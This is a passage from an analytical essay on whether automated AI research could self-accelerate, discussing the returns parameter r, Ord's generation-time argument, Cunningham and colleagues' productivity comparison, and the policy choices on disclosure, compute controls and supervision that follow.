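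A simple illustration shows how gradual this could be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an explosion will happen at one of the next ten levels of AI capability, each equally likely. If the first three levels pass without one, the probability falls only to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%

Data from the human era are relevant to the first months after automation, the period governments most need to forecast. They are much weaker evidence about what happens once AI research stops resembling human research. An estimate of r below one would therefore be some reassurance about the first automated researchers, but much less about their successors.

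### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback from AI's contribution more directly, by comparing the recent gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 9%, with the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. The threshold comes from multiplying three quantities around the loop:

r × (gain in research per index point) × (index points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

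They set r to 1 and use 6.5 for the last quantity, the number of points a model gains when its training computing power rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The gain in research per point must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

The 9% comes from comparing two dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported that AI had raised their productivity fourfold. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

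ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

Most of the inputs are weak. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one input to research, so the true research gain was probably smaller. The figure of 6.5 is based on what happens when companies use more computing power, and it applies to better software only if efficiency gains do not depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that many efficiency gains do depend on scale.

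Other errors could reverse the conclusion. The threshold depends on r, so this calculation still requires an estimate of r. If r were 1.89 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the measured 9% would be above it. The conclusion reverses at an r of about 1.8, which is well inside Tadepalli's range.

The 9% is also an average over about 16 months in which AI's usefulness was rising. As an illustration, if the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%, also above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that the increase has continued, and extrapolating it is one of the methods that give them a date in 2027.

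The comparison is therefore more useful for tracking change over time than for reaching a verdict now. If companies measured the gain from each new model in the same way, outsiders could see whether it was approaching the threshold. A few releases might show the trend within a year, much sooner than another decade of growth data would be available. The comparison would still require a value for r, and it wouldn't answer the sceptics' question about later generations of AI.

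### Would knowing r settle the matter?

Even an exact value of r would not determine how fast AI progress could become. The Jones model treats improvement as continuous, with each gain in efficiency immediately helping to produce the next. But someone has to design, train and test a better system before it can do any research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

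Ord works out two conditions for a loop made of separate generations to produce unlimited progress by a finite date. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an unlimited one. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. If instead the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit. Infinitely many generations then can't fit before any finite date, even if each one brings an enormous improvement.

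Generation times probably can't shrink towards zero, because training runs and experiments take some minimum time. Ord expects progress to speed up as AI takes over the research, then settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate, and finally level off as software approaches its limits. The practical question is how fast that exponential growth would be.

In a simple illustration, r determines how soon progress reaches its top speed, and the minimum generation time determines what that speed is. Suppose that each generation doubles efficiency, β is 1, the first doubling takes four and a half months, and no generation can take less than a month. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last until progress reaches the one-month minimum after about a year. Efficiency then doubles every month, or rises about 4,000-fold a year. If r is 1.07, progress would reach the same speed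 only after six years and 31 doublings. Software would probably run into other limits first, since 31 doublings is a two-billion-fold improvement.

Ord also warns against relying on measurements from a limited period, because whether growth becomes infinite depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of technology. Returns measured over a few years can't confirm or rule out infinite growth without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. High returns now are still some evidence for an explosion, and low returns some evidence against. But near the threshold, small differences in returns lead to very different futures, and the available measurements are too rough to detect those differences.

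Ord's strictest results concern infinite growth, but a government would care about a hundredfold acceleration whether or not it continued forever. For that purpose r is still useful, because it indicates whether the acceleration would sustain itself at first. A precise value of r would also leave open whether Tadepalli's second condition holds, which is that AI must learn to do the remaining research tasks quickly enough.

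An r below one would not make automation safe either. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would go through a decade of progress every year. Even a speed-up that fades could be disruptive. Suppose that automation raises the pace of software progress tenfold overnight, from 0.92 to 9.2 per year, and that λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so that r is 0.7. The Jones model then gives, after t years,

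A = (1 + 0.3 × 9.2 × t)^(1/0.3)

After one year, software is about 83 times as efficient as at the start, a gain that would have taken nearly five years at the old pace. Progress slows throughout, as the theory predicts for an r below one, but the slowdown might come too late to help anyone who had less than a year to prepare.

### Decisions that can wait and decisions that can't

A better estimate of r is worth waiting for only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a precaution is useful only if r is above one. It is then worth taking when the probability that r is above one is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the harm it would prevent.

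A precaution that costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent makes sense at any probability above 10%, so today's 56% is far more than enough. Doubling the evidence would bring the probability below 10% only 6.6% of the time, so there is little reason to delay. It would justify a drastic measure that makes sense only at 90% or more 14.5% of the time. New evidence changes decisions most often when the threshold is close to the current probability. For a precaution that makes sense at 50%, three more years of data would reverse the decision about 35% of the time under the slow rule and 40% under the fast rule. The decision-maker's chance of correctly judging whether returns are above or below one would rise from 56% to about 64% under the slow rule or 73% under the fast rule, but waiting would leave them exposed to whatever happened during those three years.

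A better estimate of r could change the choice between controlling hardware and controlling research. If r is below one after allowing for experiments, freezing the supply of computing power would eventually slow software progress. If r is above one, progress could keep accelerating on the chips that companies already have, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to restrict the research itself. That would be far more intrusive, so it would be valuable to know whether it was necessary. A better estimate would also inform Tadepalli's proposal to cap efficiency progress, since the right cap depends on how r compares with one.

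Some rules avoid the problem by responding to the pace of progress, so nobody needs to know r to apply them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's safety policy. The company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" applies when its AI capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the change. Anthropic has said that it may be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. An estimate of r would help to predict whether it will compound, but the company will have to decide how to respond before it has a reliable estimate.

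Governments and companies also have to decide, without a better estimate of r, whether to let AI systems take over research in the next year or two, how closely people should supervise them, and what to do if progress suddenly speeds up. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or slow down now because they think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. Their case depends much more on when AI research is automated and on the state of safety research than on the exact value of r.

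Disclosure rules have to come before the estimate, because the estimate depends on the data they would provide. Almost all of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured measures to make AI research more transparent, though they were split on whether regulators should set firm limits. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. They could also report the spending and efficiency figures needed to estimate r. If such a rule takes effect only after the research is automated, the records from the transition may be incomplete or missing.
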